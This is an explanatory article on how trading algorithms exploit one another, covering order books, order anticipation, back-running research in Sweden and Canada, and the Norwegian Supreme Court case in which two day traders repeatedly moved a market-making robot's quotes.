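# How trading algorithms have exploited one another, and what that suggests for AI agents

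## Order books, trading algorithms and the ways one can exploit another

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to decide when and at what price to buy or sell in a financial market, and to send the orders. Since the 2000s, programs have done most of the trading on large exchanges. Many of them provide a service, such as standing ready to trade with anyone, or carry out a purchase that a fund manager has already decided on. Others make money by predicting what another program is about to do, pushing it into doing something, or misleading it. This is exploitation, which means profiting at another party's expense by using a model of the rule that party follows. Exploitation in this sense can be legal or illegal.

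Trading in the United States took decades to move from manual to automated, and some stocks changed much later than others. By 2010, trading in stocks listed on NASDAQ, one of the two main US exchanges, had been highly automated for more than ten years. The New York Stock Exchange traded its listed stocks mainly by hand, on a floor, until October 2006, but then automated quickly. The average time to fill a small order that could trade immediately fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same period, the daily number of trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. These figures come from a January 2010 concept release by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The agency uses concept releases to seek public comment before it proposes any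 rule.

### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book lists limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell a stated amount at a stated price or better. Each order stays in the book until someone fills it or its owner cancels it. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) describes a limit order as a "disclosed buy/sell intention", and because traders can watch the book in real time, they can see that intention almost as soon as the order arrives. The exchange ranks orders by price and, at the same price, usually by time of arrival. The best bid is the highest price at which someone is offering to buy, the best ask is the lowest price at which someone is offering to sell, and the spread is the gap between them.

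The small book below adapts an example from Gould and colleagues. A lot is the smallest amount the market trades, here 100 shares.

| Price | Waiting orders | Lots before the sale | Lots after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.55 | to sell | 4 | 4 |
| $1.54 | to sell | 2 | 2 |
| $1.53 | to sell | 3 | 3 |
| $1.50 | to buy | 2 | 0 |
| $1.49 | to buy | 1 | 0 |
| $1.48 | to buy | 3 | 2 |

Before the sale, the best bid is $1.50, the best ask is $1.53 and the midpoint between them is $1.515. A trader then sends a market order to sell four lots, or 400 shares. A market order trades immediately against the orders already waiting in the book. Two lots sell at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, so the seller receives $597 instead of the $600 that all four lots would have brought at the best bid. The best bid is now $1.48, the spread has widened from three cents to five, and the midpoint has dropped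 by a cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the company. This change in price, caused by a trade or an order itself, is called price impact.

Prices can also move without any trade. In the original book, a new limit order to buy three lots at $1.51 raises the best bid to $1.51 and the midpoint to $1.52. Cancelling every order at the best bid or best ask also moves the midpoint. So a program that estimates value from the midpoint relies partly on orders that their owners may cancel a moment later.

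Traders use both kinds of order, and choosing between them involves a trade-off. A market order is certain to trade if enough orders are waiting to match it, but it never gets a better price than the best one available. A limit order may get a better price, or may never trade. Gould and colleagues treat the spread as a measure of how highly the market values trading immediately.

### What each kind of program has to show

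A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, hoping to earn the spread between the two prices. It has to show its quotes to do business, so other traders can also see how it changes them. The SEC noted that a fast market maker with orders at many prices may cancel 90% of them or more, often within a second. Market-making programs in currency trading typically steer their holdings back towards zero, according to *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements. Some dealers do this by raising or lowering their quotes depending on whether they want to buy or sell, which can reveal their holdings to the rest of the market.

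A market maker also runs the risk that its quotes go out of date. When news changes what a share is worth, it has to cancel the old quote before a faster trader hits it, a practice known as sniping or latency arbitrage. Li, Wang and Ye (2019), in *Who Provides Liquidity, and When?*, set this out in a model that simplifies an earlier one by Budish, Cramton and Shim. A share's value jumps by an amount *d*, up or down, at a rate λ_J, while ordinary investors' orders arrive at a rate λ_I. There are *N* equally fast traders, one of whom is quoting, and after a jump that trader loses the race to the other *N* − 1 with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*. With ten traders that is nine times in ten. Quoting has to pay as well as sniping does, or nobody would quote, and setting the two equal gives

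half the spread = *d* × λ_J / (λ_I + λ_J).

If each price jump is ten cents and investors' orders come nine times as often as jumps, half the spread is one cent. The model leaves out every other reason for a spread, such as the cost of holding stock, so investors in it pay that cent only because quotes can go stale.

Execution algorithms split a large order into many small ones to limit the price movement it causes. In BIS's example, a $100 million order becomes 100 orders of $1 million. The simplest kind spreads trades evenly over time, so it would sell $60 million in an hour at about $1 million a minute. BIS found this to be the most widely used type in currency markets. Another kind follows past trading volume, selling more at hours that are usually busy. A third targets a share of current volume, so it speeds up when the market is active, slows down when it is quiet, and is not guaranteed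 to finish by a given time.

An execution algorithm must reveal its trades, which all go in one direction. Trading more slowly makes each trade less conspicuous but exposes the owner for longer to other causes of price changes. BIS calls this a trilemma because no such algorithm can minimise price impact, minimise exposure to market movements and guarantee completion all at once. Some trace of the large order is therefore almost unavoidable. In market data, purchases do tend to follow purchases, and sales to follow sales, over long stretches, and BIS thinks this is probably caused by order splitting.

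Prices are far harder to predict than the flow of orders, because each small order's effect on the price fades slowly, and this fading roughly offsets the push from the orders that predictably follow. To profit from the pattern in orders, a trader probably has to predict it better than the market as a whole already does.

High-frequency traders use a range of strategies, but they all trade by computer at very high speed and usually hold positions only briefly. In 2010 the SEC found no settled definition of the term. It listed traits commonly attributed to these firms, including servers placed next to the exchange's own, large numbers of quickly cancelled orders, and ending the day with almost no position. The estimates it cited typically attributed at least half of US stock trading to them. Many are market makers. A high-frequency firm that is not quoting prices can stay hidden until it sees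 a price it likes, but each time it takes one, it reveals what it will accept.

Other programs can use that knowledge harmlessly. In the model of Li and colleagues, suppose a share is worth $10.00 and fast traders quote $9.99 and $10.01. An execution algorithm with shares to buy can post an offer to buy at $10.00 instead of paying $10.01. A fast trader will sell to it immediately, since taking someone else's price carries no risk of sniping. The buyer saves a cent a share because its program is designed around the fast trader's rule, and the fast trader loses nothing. The result is theoretical, but it illustrates that using a model of another program is exploitation only when the other side loses by it.

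### How an outsider can learn a rule and use it

A trading program turns observations into orders. On an electronic market, most of the observations are public, since they consist of the order book and the record of trades, and so are most of the orders. Anyone who records both can use them to work out the program's rule. The data usually lack names, so an outsider has to identify one program's orders by regularities in their size, delay and spacing. The SEC's *Research and Analysis* page describes a study of quote lifetimes from October 2013 whose data suggest that some programs operate "at pre-defined periodic rates", and not only in response to rapid changes in the market.

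A rule that reacts to the market is even easier to learn, because an outsider can experiment on it by repeatedly sending small orders and watching how the quotes move. A human dealer would probably grow suspicious after a while, but a fixed program keeps responding the same way.

Hiding orders does not fully prevent this. Many exchanges let a trader display part of an order and hold the rest in reserve, and private venues known as dark pools do not publish their best prices. Traders search for hidden orders with "pinging" orders, which either trade at once or are cancelled. If a ping trades at a price where the book showed no orders, the trader learns that a hidden order was there.

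Knowing the rule is profitable only if the reaction is worth more than it costs to trigger and the owner leaves the rule in place for long enough. For example, a market maker might raise both its quotes by a cent after any purchase, however small. A trader could then make a few tiny purchases to raise the market maker's bid, and sell it a large amount at the higher price. Every market maker has to react to trades, so the weakness is that this one ignores their size.

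Owners can make their programs less regular. Current versions of the time-based execution algorithm vary the timing of each order and may run ahead of or behind schedule within limits, partly to be less predictable. This helps only to a degree, because the program still has to sell its $60 million within the hour, and random timing doesn't change the direction of its trades.

### Order anticipation, momentum ignition and spoofing

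In its 2010 release, the SEC asked for comment on two such tactics that it said might cause serious problems for long-term investors. It called them "order anticipation" and "momentum ignition", and both labels are still in use.

The SEC described order anticipation as a strategy in which a firm tries to "ascertain the existence of one or more large buyers (sellers)" and trades ahead of them. When the firm finds a large buyer, it buys first, waits for the large order to push the price up, and then sells, perhaps to that same buyer. The large order also limits the firm's losses, because the firm can still sell to the buyer if the price starts to fall. The SEC compared this to holding a free option.

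The SEC's definition of order anticipation excludes conduct that was already illegal, such as a broker misusing a client's order. It covers only detection by legitimate means, such as pinging or using software to find patterns in public data. It also excludes the ordinary search for someone to trade with. An investor who wants to buy looks for a large seller, and both gain when they meet. A firm practising order anticipation hardly cares whether it finds a buyer or a seller, because it will trade in the same direction as whichever it finds.

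Order anticipation is older than computerized trading. In its release, the SEC quoted a 2003 textbook by Larry Harris, *Trading and Exchanges*, which calls order anticipators "parasitic traders" who make prices no more informative. The SEC left open whether fast computers had made things worse, since large investors had acquired fast tools too. The practice is also hard to measure. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found patterns consistent with fast firms anticipating orders seconds ahead, but could not tell whether those firms were simply reacting faster to news.

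The SEC describes momentum ignition as a strategy in which a firm starts a series of orders and trades "in an attempt to ignite a rapid price move either up or down". The firm takes its position early and closes it after the price has moved. It may be trying to trigger other traders' algorithms, or stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. The SEC thought thinly traded stocks were the most exposed, because a small amount of trading can move their prices a long way.

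This description of momentum ignition includes real trades, but also the rapid placing and cancelling of orders to "spoof" other traders' algorithms into action, and even false rumours. It is clearer to use the term only for making real trades to set off a price move by others, then closing the position at the new price. Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone fills them, so that others misread supply or demand. Layering is spoofing at several price levels. A high cancellation rate does not prove spoofing, since honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. The difference is the trader's intent when placing the order, which is much harder to observe.

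The release was a set of questions, and the SEC said it had reached no conclusions, so the release is poor evidence of how common either strategy was. The labels still caught on, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, an overview for US legislators, uses both as its examples of "aggressive" strategies, as opposed to "passive" ones such as market making.

### Predicting, provoking and deceiving

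Put more simply, the practices behind these labels differ in what the exploiting trader does to the information the other program receives. Suppose a pension fund's execution algorithm is buying a million shares. It aims to make up a tenth of all trading, and it pays a little more whenever the book shows many more buyers than sellers.

If an algorithm fills a large order by buying after every burst of trading, a rival can notice the pattern and predict its purchases. The rival buys during the next burst and sells to the algorithm at a higher price. The rival's own purchases help push that price up, but the large order and the trading volume that triggered the algorithm's purchases would have existed without the rival.

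The rival can instead provoke the algorithm by first buying shares and then trading heavily enough to raise the total volume. The algorithm counts those trades and buys faster, which raises the value of the shares the rival already holds. Every recorded trade is real, and the rival bears the risk of each one. The algorithm's rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more buying, but here the rival created the extra volume to make the algorithm buy.

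Deceiving the algorithm takes less money. The rival posts large orders to buy, slightly below the best bid, intending to cancel them. The algorithm counts them as demand and raises the price it will pay. The rival then sells at that price and cancels the large orders. These orders signal a false intention to buy, but anyone can trade against them until they are cancelled, so the rival runs some risk of ending up with shares it does not want.

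Strategies do not always fit a single category. A ping is a genuine order whose main purpose may be to gather information, and a trader can mix real trades with orders it intends to cancel, as the SEC's account of momentum ignition shows. The distinction still matters to the pension fund, because a defence against one kind of exploitation may not work against another. Random timing makes the fund's algorithm harder to predict but does not protect it from false orders. Ignoring orders until they trade would protect it from false orders, but the algorithm would lose the information in genuine ones and would be just as easy to provoke.

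## Fast traders who anticipate large institutional orders

Pension funds and other large investors usually split a big order into many trades, which can take hours to complete. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) reports that the average large order in Canadian stocks in 2012 and 2013 was worth about $720,000 and took 118 trades over three hours. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) covers four big investors in Swedish stocks, whose average order was $2.2 million and took 156 trades over a little more than four hours. A fast trader therefore has plenty of time to notice such an order and trade ahead of the rest of it.

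### What a split order leaves in the trading record

Suppose a fund's execution algorithm buys 150,000 shares over five hours, 1,000 every two minutes. The public record of trades does not name the buyer, but after half an hour it contains fifteen purchases of the same size at equal intervals. A program that searches for repeated sizes and spacings can find them. A market maker would have sold about as often as it bought, but all fifteen trades are purchases, so the buyer is probably building a position.

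The fast trader still doesn't know how many shares the fund wants, and has to guess from how long such runs usually last. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the order will continue and push the price up by five cents, and a 40% chance that the order has finished and the price will slip back by three. Buying now earns an expected 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 cents a share, before costs. If the fund keeps buying, the trader sells to it, or to anyone else, at the higher price. The fund then pays more for its remaining shares because the trader's purchases, as well as its own, pushed up the price.

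Real algorithms are less regular than this one, but the regularity they do have seems to be costly. Sağlam (2018) found that orders cost more to fill when the trade sizes, the gaps between trades or the speed of execution were more regular. Sağlam's explanation is that regular orders are easier to detect, and Yang and Zhu (2020) agree in *Back-Running*. Aquilina and Ysusi (2016) found similar regularities in *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, a study of 120 UK stocks for the FCA. Traders sent unusually many orders just after the start of each second, and some slower firms regularly sent orders to different exchanges a few milliseconds apart.

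An order with no regular timing still produces a one-sided flow of trades. Korajczyk and Murphy could predict large orders from recent price changes, the balance of purchases and sales, and the balance of waiting limit orders, all of which anyone can observe. When these measures pointed to a large purchase, fast traders tended to be buying too. But the signal is faint. The average Swedish order made up only about 3% of trades in its stock while it was running.

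### How this differs from front-running

A broker handling the fund's order knows how large it is and when it will end. If the broker buys for itself before buying for the fund, it is front-running, which breaches its duty to the client and so falls outside the SEC's definition of order anticipation. Either practice may raise the price the fund pays, but an outsider has to infer the order's size and timing, and can easily be left holding shares after the fund has stopped buying.

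Trading ahead of clients may have been easier before computers. Van Kervel and Menkveld point out that orders used to pass through brokers and dealers, and that the ban on using what they learned from them was very hard to enforce because traders could tip each other off. Leaks still happen. Di Maggio and colleagues (2019), whom Yang and Zhu cite, found evidence that brokers sometimes tell favoured clients about informed orders, and that these clients profit by copying them. Some traders who seem to be skilfully inferring orders from market data could therefore be acting on leaks.

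### A model of back-running

Yang and Zhu use "back-running" for order anticipation that relies on the part of an order that has already traded. In the simplest version of their model, one investor has done research and knows *f*, the gap between a share's true value and its current price. There are two rounds of trading. In the first, the investor orders

*x* = β*f* + *z*,

where β sets how strongly it trades on its information, and *z* is a random amount that it may add on purpose. Ordinary traders, who know nothing about the share's value, buy or sell a random amount *u*. A market maker sees only the total, *x* + *u*, and sets the price at its best estimate of the value given that total. Each back-runner then observes *x* with some error. In the second round the investor, the back-runners and the ordinary traders all trade.

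If the back-runners see *x* perfectly and the investor has added no noise, they can divide *x* by β and recover *f* exactly. They then know everything the investor knows, and compete away much of its profit in the second round. With noise, a large order might reflect a large *f* or a large *z*, and the back-runners cannot tell which. The investor knows which, so it can also profit in the second round from the mistakes its noise has caused. If the back-runners' signals about the order are poor enough, the investor does best to add no noise.

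The table applies Yang and Zhu's formulas to a case with one investor, perfect signals and equal amounts of ordinary trading in both rounds. Profits are scaled so that the investor earns 100 when there are no back-runners.

| Back-runners | Noise as a share of the variance of the investor's first order | Investor's profit | Back-runners' combined profit | Ordinary traders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
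| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 8% | 74 | 21 | 95 |
| 3 | 35% | 75 | 14 | 89 |
| 10 | 45% | 78 | 6 | 84 |

A single back-runner reduces the investor's profit by about a quarter and keeps most of that money. With ten back-runners, the investor still loses more than a fifth of its profit, but most of the loss goes to ordinary, uninformed traders. Their trading becomes cheaper because the investor's orders are now so noisy that the market maker moves the price less per share traded.

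Yang and Zhu also found that when there are enough back-runners, more precise signals lower their profits and raise the investor's. The investor responds by adding more noise to its trades, and it can exploit the trades that each back-runner makes because of errors in its own signal.

Yang and Zhu then use the model to value one real source of information. In the United States, retail brokers often send their customers' orders to a trading firm that pays for them. That firm knows which trades came from small investors, so it can subtract them from total trading to get a better idea of what institutions are doing. They estimate that back-running with this information could earn roughly $2.5 billion to $15 billion a year. These figures assume very good information about retail orders, and Yang and Zhu say they may be upper bounds. The model is also highly simplified, with only two rounds and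 a fixed amount of ordinary trading.

It also assumes that the investor has useful information. A fund that buys only because its members have paid in their contributions has none for other traders to extract. Its purchases may push the price up for a while, but the price should fall back afterwards, and a trader who joins late will probably lose money. Data on real orders can help show whether fast traders actually follow informed orders.

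### Sweden: supplying the order, then joining it

At the time of the Swedish study, the exchange revealed at the end of each day which member firms had traded with each other, so van Kervel and Menkveld could identify ten large high-frequency firms by name. They compared these firms' trades with 5,136 orders that two mutual funds, a sovereign wealth fund and a pension fund placed between January 2011 and March 2013.

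When one of the funds began buying, the fast firms at first sold about $20,000 more than they bought, on average, over several hours. If the order was still running after about seven hours of trading, which often meant the next day, they had switched to buying. After about 20 hours they had built a position of around $300,000 in the same direction as the fund. They did much the same when the funds sold, though they changed sides sooner. Only about a sixth of the purchases and a tenth of the sales lasted long enough for the fast firms to join in to a statistically significant extent.

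Fast firms might trade this way in response to certain price and volume patterns, whether or not a fund is active. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with a period of similar trading in the same stock when none of the four funds was trading. Fast firms also sold into rising prices in those periods, but did not later switch to buying. The comparison is less clear for the funds' sell orders, because fast firms showed some sign of switching even without the funds. Still, their late trading alongside the funds seems to be a response to the funds' orders.

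The fast firms first sold shares to the funds and only later competed with them. They probably needed that time to work out how long a fund would keep buying. Early on, they sold about as heavily into purchases that would last more than four hours as into shorter ones, which suggests they could not yet tell the two apart.

The orders that the fast firms later joined most heavily seem to have been those based on the most information, judging by how much of the price change remained a day after the order ended. The funds appear to have noticed when the fast firms changed sides, since their own share of trading then fell by about half.

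The cost to the funds is harder to measure. An order's cost here is its implementation shortfall, the difference between what the fund paid and what it would have paid at the midpoint price when the order began. The average was $4,294. When fast firms' trading in the order's direction was one standard deviation heavier, the fund's cost was $4,480 higher and the fast firms' gross profit was $850 higher. The fast firms joined the best-informed orders, and the prices of those shares would probably have moved against the fund anyway, so the whole $4,480 cannot be attributed to the fast firms. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim to have shown causation.

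### Canada: a fee on messages

A change in Canadian fees comes closer to an experiment. On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders for every message they sent to an exchange, not only for their trades. This affected fast market makers most, because only about 3% of the orders they posted traded. High-frequency firms sent about a fifth fewer orders. Korajczyk and Murphy compared the cost of large orders (at least $100,000) in the three months before and after the change.

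They split that cost into a fixed part, which they treat as the spread, and the price impact, which grows with the size of the order. The fixed part rose by 3.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), while the price impact fell by about 15%. By their estimates, a $200,000 order became about $46 more expensive, while a $10 million order became about $1,500 cheaper. Orders above about $2.1 million became cheaper overall. They made up only 7% of orders but about 45% of the money traded.

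The benefit was largest for investors whose past trades had been the most profitable. Their price impact fell by about 28%, while the fall for everyone else was small and statistically weaker. Fast market makers therefore seem to lower trading costs for investors placing small orders and raise them for large, well-informed investors. Consistent with this, Malinova, Park and Riordan studied the same fee and found that small investors' trading costs rose slightly, by 0.9 basis points.

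Fast firms would compete with the funds even if they weren't trying to detect the funds' orders, because a market maker that has just sold shares to a fund usually wants to buy them back. In a normal quarter of an hour, the Canadian market makers got rid of 21.6% of a moderate holding, compared with 32.4% while a large order was running. In the published version of their study, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) attribute two-thirds of the competition to this management of holdings and one-third to back-running.

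Market makers can also profit from an investor who has no private information. Capponi, Menkveld and Zhang, in *Large Orders in Small Markets*, model a large sale by someone who needs to sell. In their model, market makers always gain from the sale, but smaller investors gain only if the seller trades quickly enough.

### Anticipation over seconds

The Swedish pattern took hours to appear, but some fast traders may be able to predict orders much sooner. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (Hirschey, 2021) found that, in Nasdaq data from 2009, when fast traders bought a stock aggressively, other investors went on to buy it too over the next thirty seconds. The effect was stronger when those investors' orders would have been harder to disguise, and some fast firms were consistently better at it than others. Hirschey tested whether faster reactions to news or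 past price changes explained the results, and concluded that they did not. The data did not identify institutional orders, however, so the finding concerns slower traders in general.

Aquilina and Ysusi looked for the same thing in Britain, using 2013 data from exchanges that handled about 85% of on-exchange trading. They also tested the claim, made famous by Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, that fast firms see an investor's order arrive at one exchange and race to the next one before the rest of the order gets there.

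Aquilina and Ysusi found no evidence that fast firms were systematically anticipating slower firms' orders and trading ahead of them. When slower firms sent orders to several exchanges within a few milliseconds, fast firms traded between those orders less than 7% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Aquilina and Ysusi think this may be because London's exchanges are close together and British rules make it harder to guess where a broker will send an order next. Their result may therefore not hold in the United States.

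Over seconds and tens of seconds, the British results look more like Hirschey's. Before small and medium-sized trades by slower firms, the fast firm on the other side had started about 4% of the previous ten trades, compared with about 8% before the largest trades. Prices also kept moving in the fast firms' favour for the next half minute. Aquilina and Ysusi accept that faster reaction to news could still explain these patterns. Hirschey's tests make that less likely to be the full explanation for Nasdaq, but they don't show whether the same is true in London.

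None of these data on fast traders run past 2013. Programs on both sides have surely changed since then, so the effects may be much larger or smaller now.

### Is it unfair?

The usual complaint is that an investor pays for research and a fast trader who did none takes part of the reward. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has compared this to stealing. Gamper (2016), in the legal working paper *Is high frequency trading fair?*, accepts that order anticipation may be socially wasteful but argues that it is generally not unfair. He does think it unfair that some firms can place their servers next to the exchange's.

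Defenders can also argue that the fast trader uses public information, owes the fund nothing, and moves the price sooner towards the value that the fund's research has uncovered. The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because a back-runner adds no information of its own about the company. It depends on whether the fund would still do the research if it had to share the profit.

Aquilina and Ysusi give the example of a fund manager whose analysts expect a company's earnings to be higher than the market thinks. If the company is about to publish those earnings anyway, the research gives the manager a short head start and does little for anyone else, so discouraging it does society almost no harm. But if the analysts have found something that would otherwise have stayed unknown, discouraging such research makes prices less accurate.

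The Canadian results give some reason to worry about this, since the cost fell mainly on the investors with the best records. Weller (2018) found that where algorithmic trading was more active, prices before earnings announcements reflected less of the coming news. But Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) found that fast traders on average trade in the direction of lasting price changes, which makes prices more accurate. Both findings could be right, because fast traders might spread existing information quickly and still leave investors with less reason to collect new information.

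Theoretical results are also mixed. In an earlier version of *Back-Running* with a single back-runner, Yang and Zhu (2016) concluded that back-running makes prices slower to reflect the investor's information. In the later version, the effect varies. For instance, when signals are perfect and there are many back-runners, adding more makes prices more accurate only if there is more ordinary trading in the second round than in the first.

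### What it costs to hide an order

Large investors can make their orders harder to detect by varying the size of each trade, the time between trades and the overall speed. But the random part of an order is still traded, so in the model the investor sometimes buys more than its information justifies and sometimes less. With ten back-runners, nearly half of the variance in its first order is unrelated to its information.

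Another option is to finish sooner. Most of the Swedish orders ended before the fast firms changed sides, so a fund that finished within a few hours would usually have avoided the worst effects. But trading faster moves the price more, and Korajczyk and Murphy found that quicker orders cost more. Van Kervel and Menkveld think investors weigh the extra profit from trading heavily on good information against the greater chance of being detected.

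A broker sending an order to several exchanges can time the pieces to arrive together. Among British orders that slower firms sent to more than one exchange within a second, about 80% arrived within four milliseconds of each other and 35% in the same millisecond. This leaves fast firms almost no time to see a trade on one exchange and react on another. However, timing the pieces this way doesn't hide a series of purchases that lasts all afternoon.

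A fund can also hide its orders. Hidden orders on an ordinary exchange typically wait behind visible ones at the same price, so they may take longer to trade, and other traders can still find them by pinging. Dark pools hide orders better. In Britain, their trades took place at the midpoint between the best bid and best ask, so outsiders could not tell even afterwards whether a buyer or a seller had started the trade. But dark pools handled less than 10% of trading in 2013, and a fund with millions of shares to buy might not have found enough sellers there.

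A fund that hides its purchases from fast traders also hides them from funds that want to sell, which are the counterparties it would most like to find. In Finnish stocks in 2007, van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) identified 30,092 large orders, many of which overlapped. While an average order was running, other large orders in the opposite direction accounted for 17.3% of all trading in the market, and having such a counterparty greatly affected what an investor paid.

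Secrecy has another drawback for investors with no private information, because it makes their orders look like informed ones. Choi, Larsen and Seppi predict that investors who are only rebalancing their portfolios will trade predictably on purpose, so that market makers can see they are not trading on private information.

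## Two Norwegian day traders and a market-making robot

Fast traders who anticipate a fund's order profit from purchases the fund would have made anyway. By contrast, in the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders, who bought and sold shares within the day to profit from small price swings, made a market maker's program change its prices and then traded with it at the new prices. Norway's Supreme Court acquitted both men on 2 May 2012. Its judgment, Norges Høyesterett (2012), describes their method step by step. The two sides had stopped disputing the facts by the time of the first appeal, which left the legal question of whether it is a crime to profit from the predictable mistakes of a trading program.

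The judgment does not name the men, but Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby. They did not know each other, and each found the weakness on his own.

### Quotes that moved after every trade

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the US broker Interactive Brokers that specialised in automated trading. On most days the program, which the court called a robot, offered to both buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo stock exchange from opening to close. The case concerned three of these shares, all thinly traded, issued by the power company Hafslund and the shipping companies Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell.

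Timber Hill's robot raised its bid and its ask after every sale, however few shares it had sold, and even if the buyer had taken only part of its offer. It lowered them in the same way after every purchase. A market maker has good reason to raise its prices after a sale, but one would expect it to raise them more after a large sale than after a tiny one.

Both men worked this out by watching orders and trades. Information Age reported that Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper the system was "fairly obvious". "After acting against it a few times, you see ..." he said.

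The trader first bought a fairly large block of shares at the robot's normal asking price. The trade confirmed that the seller was Timber Hill, and the robot automatically raised its quotes. The trader then bought a small part of what the robot was offering at the new asking price, and the robot withdrew the rest and raised both quotes again. He kept making small purchases until the robot's bid was well above the price of the original block, and then sold everything back to the robot. This sometimes took several sales, and because the robot lowered its quotes after each one, the last shares sold for less than the first. The men also used the method in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the quotes down with small sales and buying back more cheaply.

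Prosecutors charged one man with 42 incidents between November 2007 and March 2008, and the other with 30 between January and March 2008. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per incident on average. Brokerage fees reduced these gains somewhat, and not every attempt made money.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 100, and moves both quotes by half a krone after any trade. The figures are invented, but the rule is the one the court described.

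| Trader's action | Money paid or received | Robot's bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares at 100 | −100,000 | 99.50 / 100.50 |
| Buys 10 at 100.50 | −1,005 | 100 / 101 |
| Buys 10 at 101 | −1,010 | 100.50 / 101.50 |
| Buys 10 at 101.50 | −1,015 | 101 / 102 |
| Buys 10 at 102 | −1,020 | 101.50 / 102.50 |
| Buys 10 at 102.50 | −1,025 | 102 / 103 |
| Buys 10 at 103 | −1,030 | 102.50 / 103.50 |
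| Sells 530 at 102.50 | +54,325 | 102 / 103 |
| Sells 530 at 102 | +54,060 | 101.50 / 102.50 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner for 1,060 shares and sells them for 108,385, a profit of 2,280 kroner. The robot ends with as many shares as it started with, but its quotes are 2.50 kroner higher because it has counted seven purchases and two sales.

The trader profits by moving the price with purchases of ten shares and collecting the gain on more than a thousand. If the robot had instead moved its quotes in proportion to trade size, by half a krone for every 1,000 shares, the six small purchases together would have raised its bid by only 0.03 kroner. The trader would then have lost about 530 kroner, even after selling everything back in a single trade.

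The trader also needs to be the only one trading with the robot. If other people made five small sales to it just before the trader sold, they would push its bid back down to 100 kroner, and the trader would lose 370 kroner. This is why the men chose thinly traded shares and usually completed the sequence within a few minutes.

### A clear case of momentum ignition

The men's conduct closely fits the term "momentum ignition", though the Supreme Court did not use it. All the trades were real, and each purchase left the men owning shares they could lose money on. That separates their method from spoofing, which is a crime in the United States.

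This is probably the clearest documented case of the practice, because the court knew what the men were trying to do and that the robot's rule had raised the price. From market data alone, a series of rapid purchases could be the work of an impatient buyer, and the price rise that follows could have many causes.

The case was also simpler than those that worried the SEC in 2010, in which traders would set off many other algorithms or stop-loss orders at once. In Oslo a single program both moved the price and bought the shares back at the higher price, so the men did not need anyone else to follow. Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, who prosecuted the case, said in a presentation a month after the judgment that one could ask whether this was "counterparty manipulation" and not manipulation of the market (*Robotsaken*, 2012). He answered that the case was about manipulation of the market.

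The exchange's surveillance system raised automatic alarms about the trading several times from December 2007, and in February 2008 the exchange assigned someone to investigate. On 14 March the head of surveillance halted trading in Odfjell shares because their price was swinging so much.

### Why the trades fitted the ban

Prosecutors charged the men under a section of Norway's Securities Trading Act that implemented a 2003 European Union directive on market abuse. The section bans trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, "false, incorrect or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, and those that secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level.

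Oslo's district court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. A year later the appeal court acquitted them, and prosecutors took the case to the Supreme Court.

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades fitted the wording of the ban. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted that much ordinary share trading aims to profit from short-term price swings, with no interest in owning part of a company. These men differed because they meant their small purchases to create the swing. Webster thought it natural to regard such purchases as misleading signals of demand.

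The expert witnesses objected that a rational observer who saw the pattern repeated would realise what was going on, because someone who really wanted the shares would have bought everything on offer at the lower price before paying a higher one. Webster replied that spotting this would take a trained eye. Other traders could see that all the purchases went through the same broker, but not that they came from one person, and the activity might have persuaded them that the shares were attracting special interest.

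The trades were real and sometimes lost money, but this did not help the defence because the ban covers real trades as well as fictitious ones. Webster also found the prices artificial because the men had produced them by exploiting the robot's automatic response rather than through ordinary supply and demand.

The appeal court had held that a trader "secures" an artificial price only if it lasts for some time. But the European Court of Justice had ruled otherwise in July 2011, in a case where a trader held a price down at €73 for one second, bought 4,350 shares in that second, and could have made almost 10% within minutes. Webster followed that ruling. She also rejected the defence's argument that securing a price requires great financial strength, because these two men had been strong enough to create an artificial price and use it.

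### Why the men were acquitted anyway

Norwegian criminal law has a general principle that courts should not punish conduct that fits the wording of a statute but that legislators did not mean to criminalise. Webster thought the manipulation ban needed such a limit because its wording covers a good deal of normal trading. One of her examples was an investor who splits a large purchase into small orders to keep the price from rising. Splitting the purchase gives a misleading picture of demand, but large funds do it every day.

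The statute exempts trades that have a legitimate reason and follow a market practice approved by Norway's financial regulator, but the regulator had approved no practice like the traders'. Webster concluded that there was also an unwritten exception, and that whether it applied depended mainly on how the market regards the conduct and whether the conduct harmed the market or could have done so.

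Some considerations favoured conviction. The men clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. They had also caused brief price changes that later reversed, which Norwegian regulations list as a possible sign of manipulation.

But the experts and some people in the industry had told the court that the market generally accepted this kind of trading. Webster also noted that Timber Hill had stopped adjusting its quotes in this way, so the men had helped to remove an inefficiency. She thought their method was related to ordinary trading, much of which consists of predicting how others will act and adapting to it. They had acted openly and given no false information, and they were small traders who could do little harm to the market.

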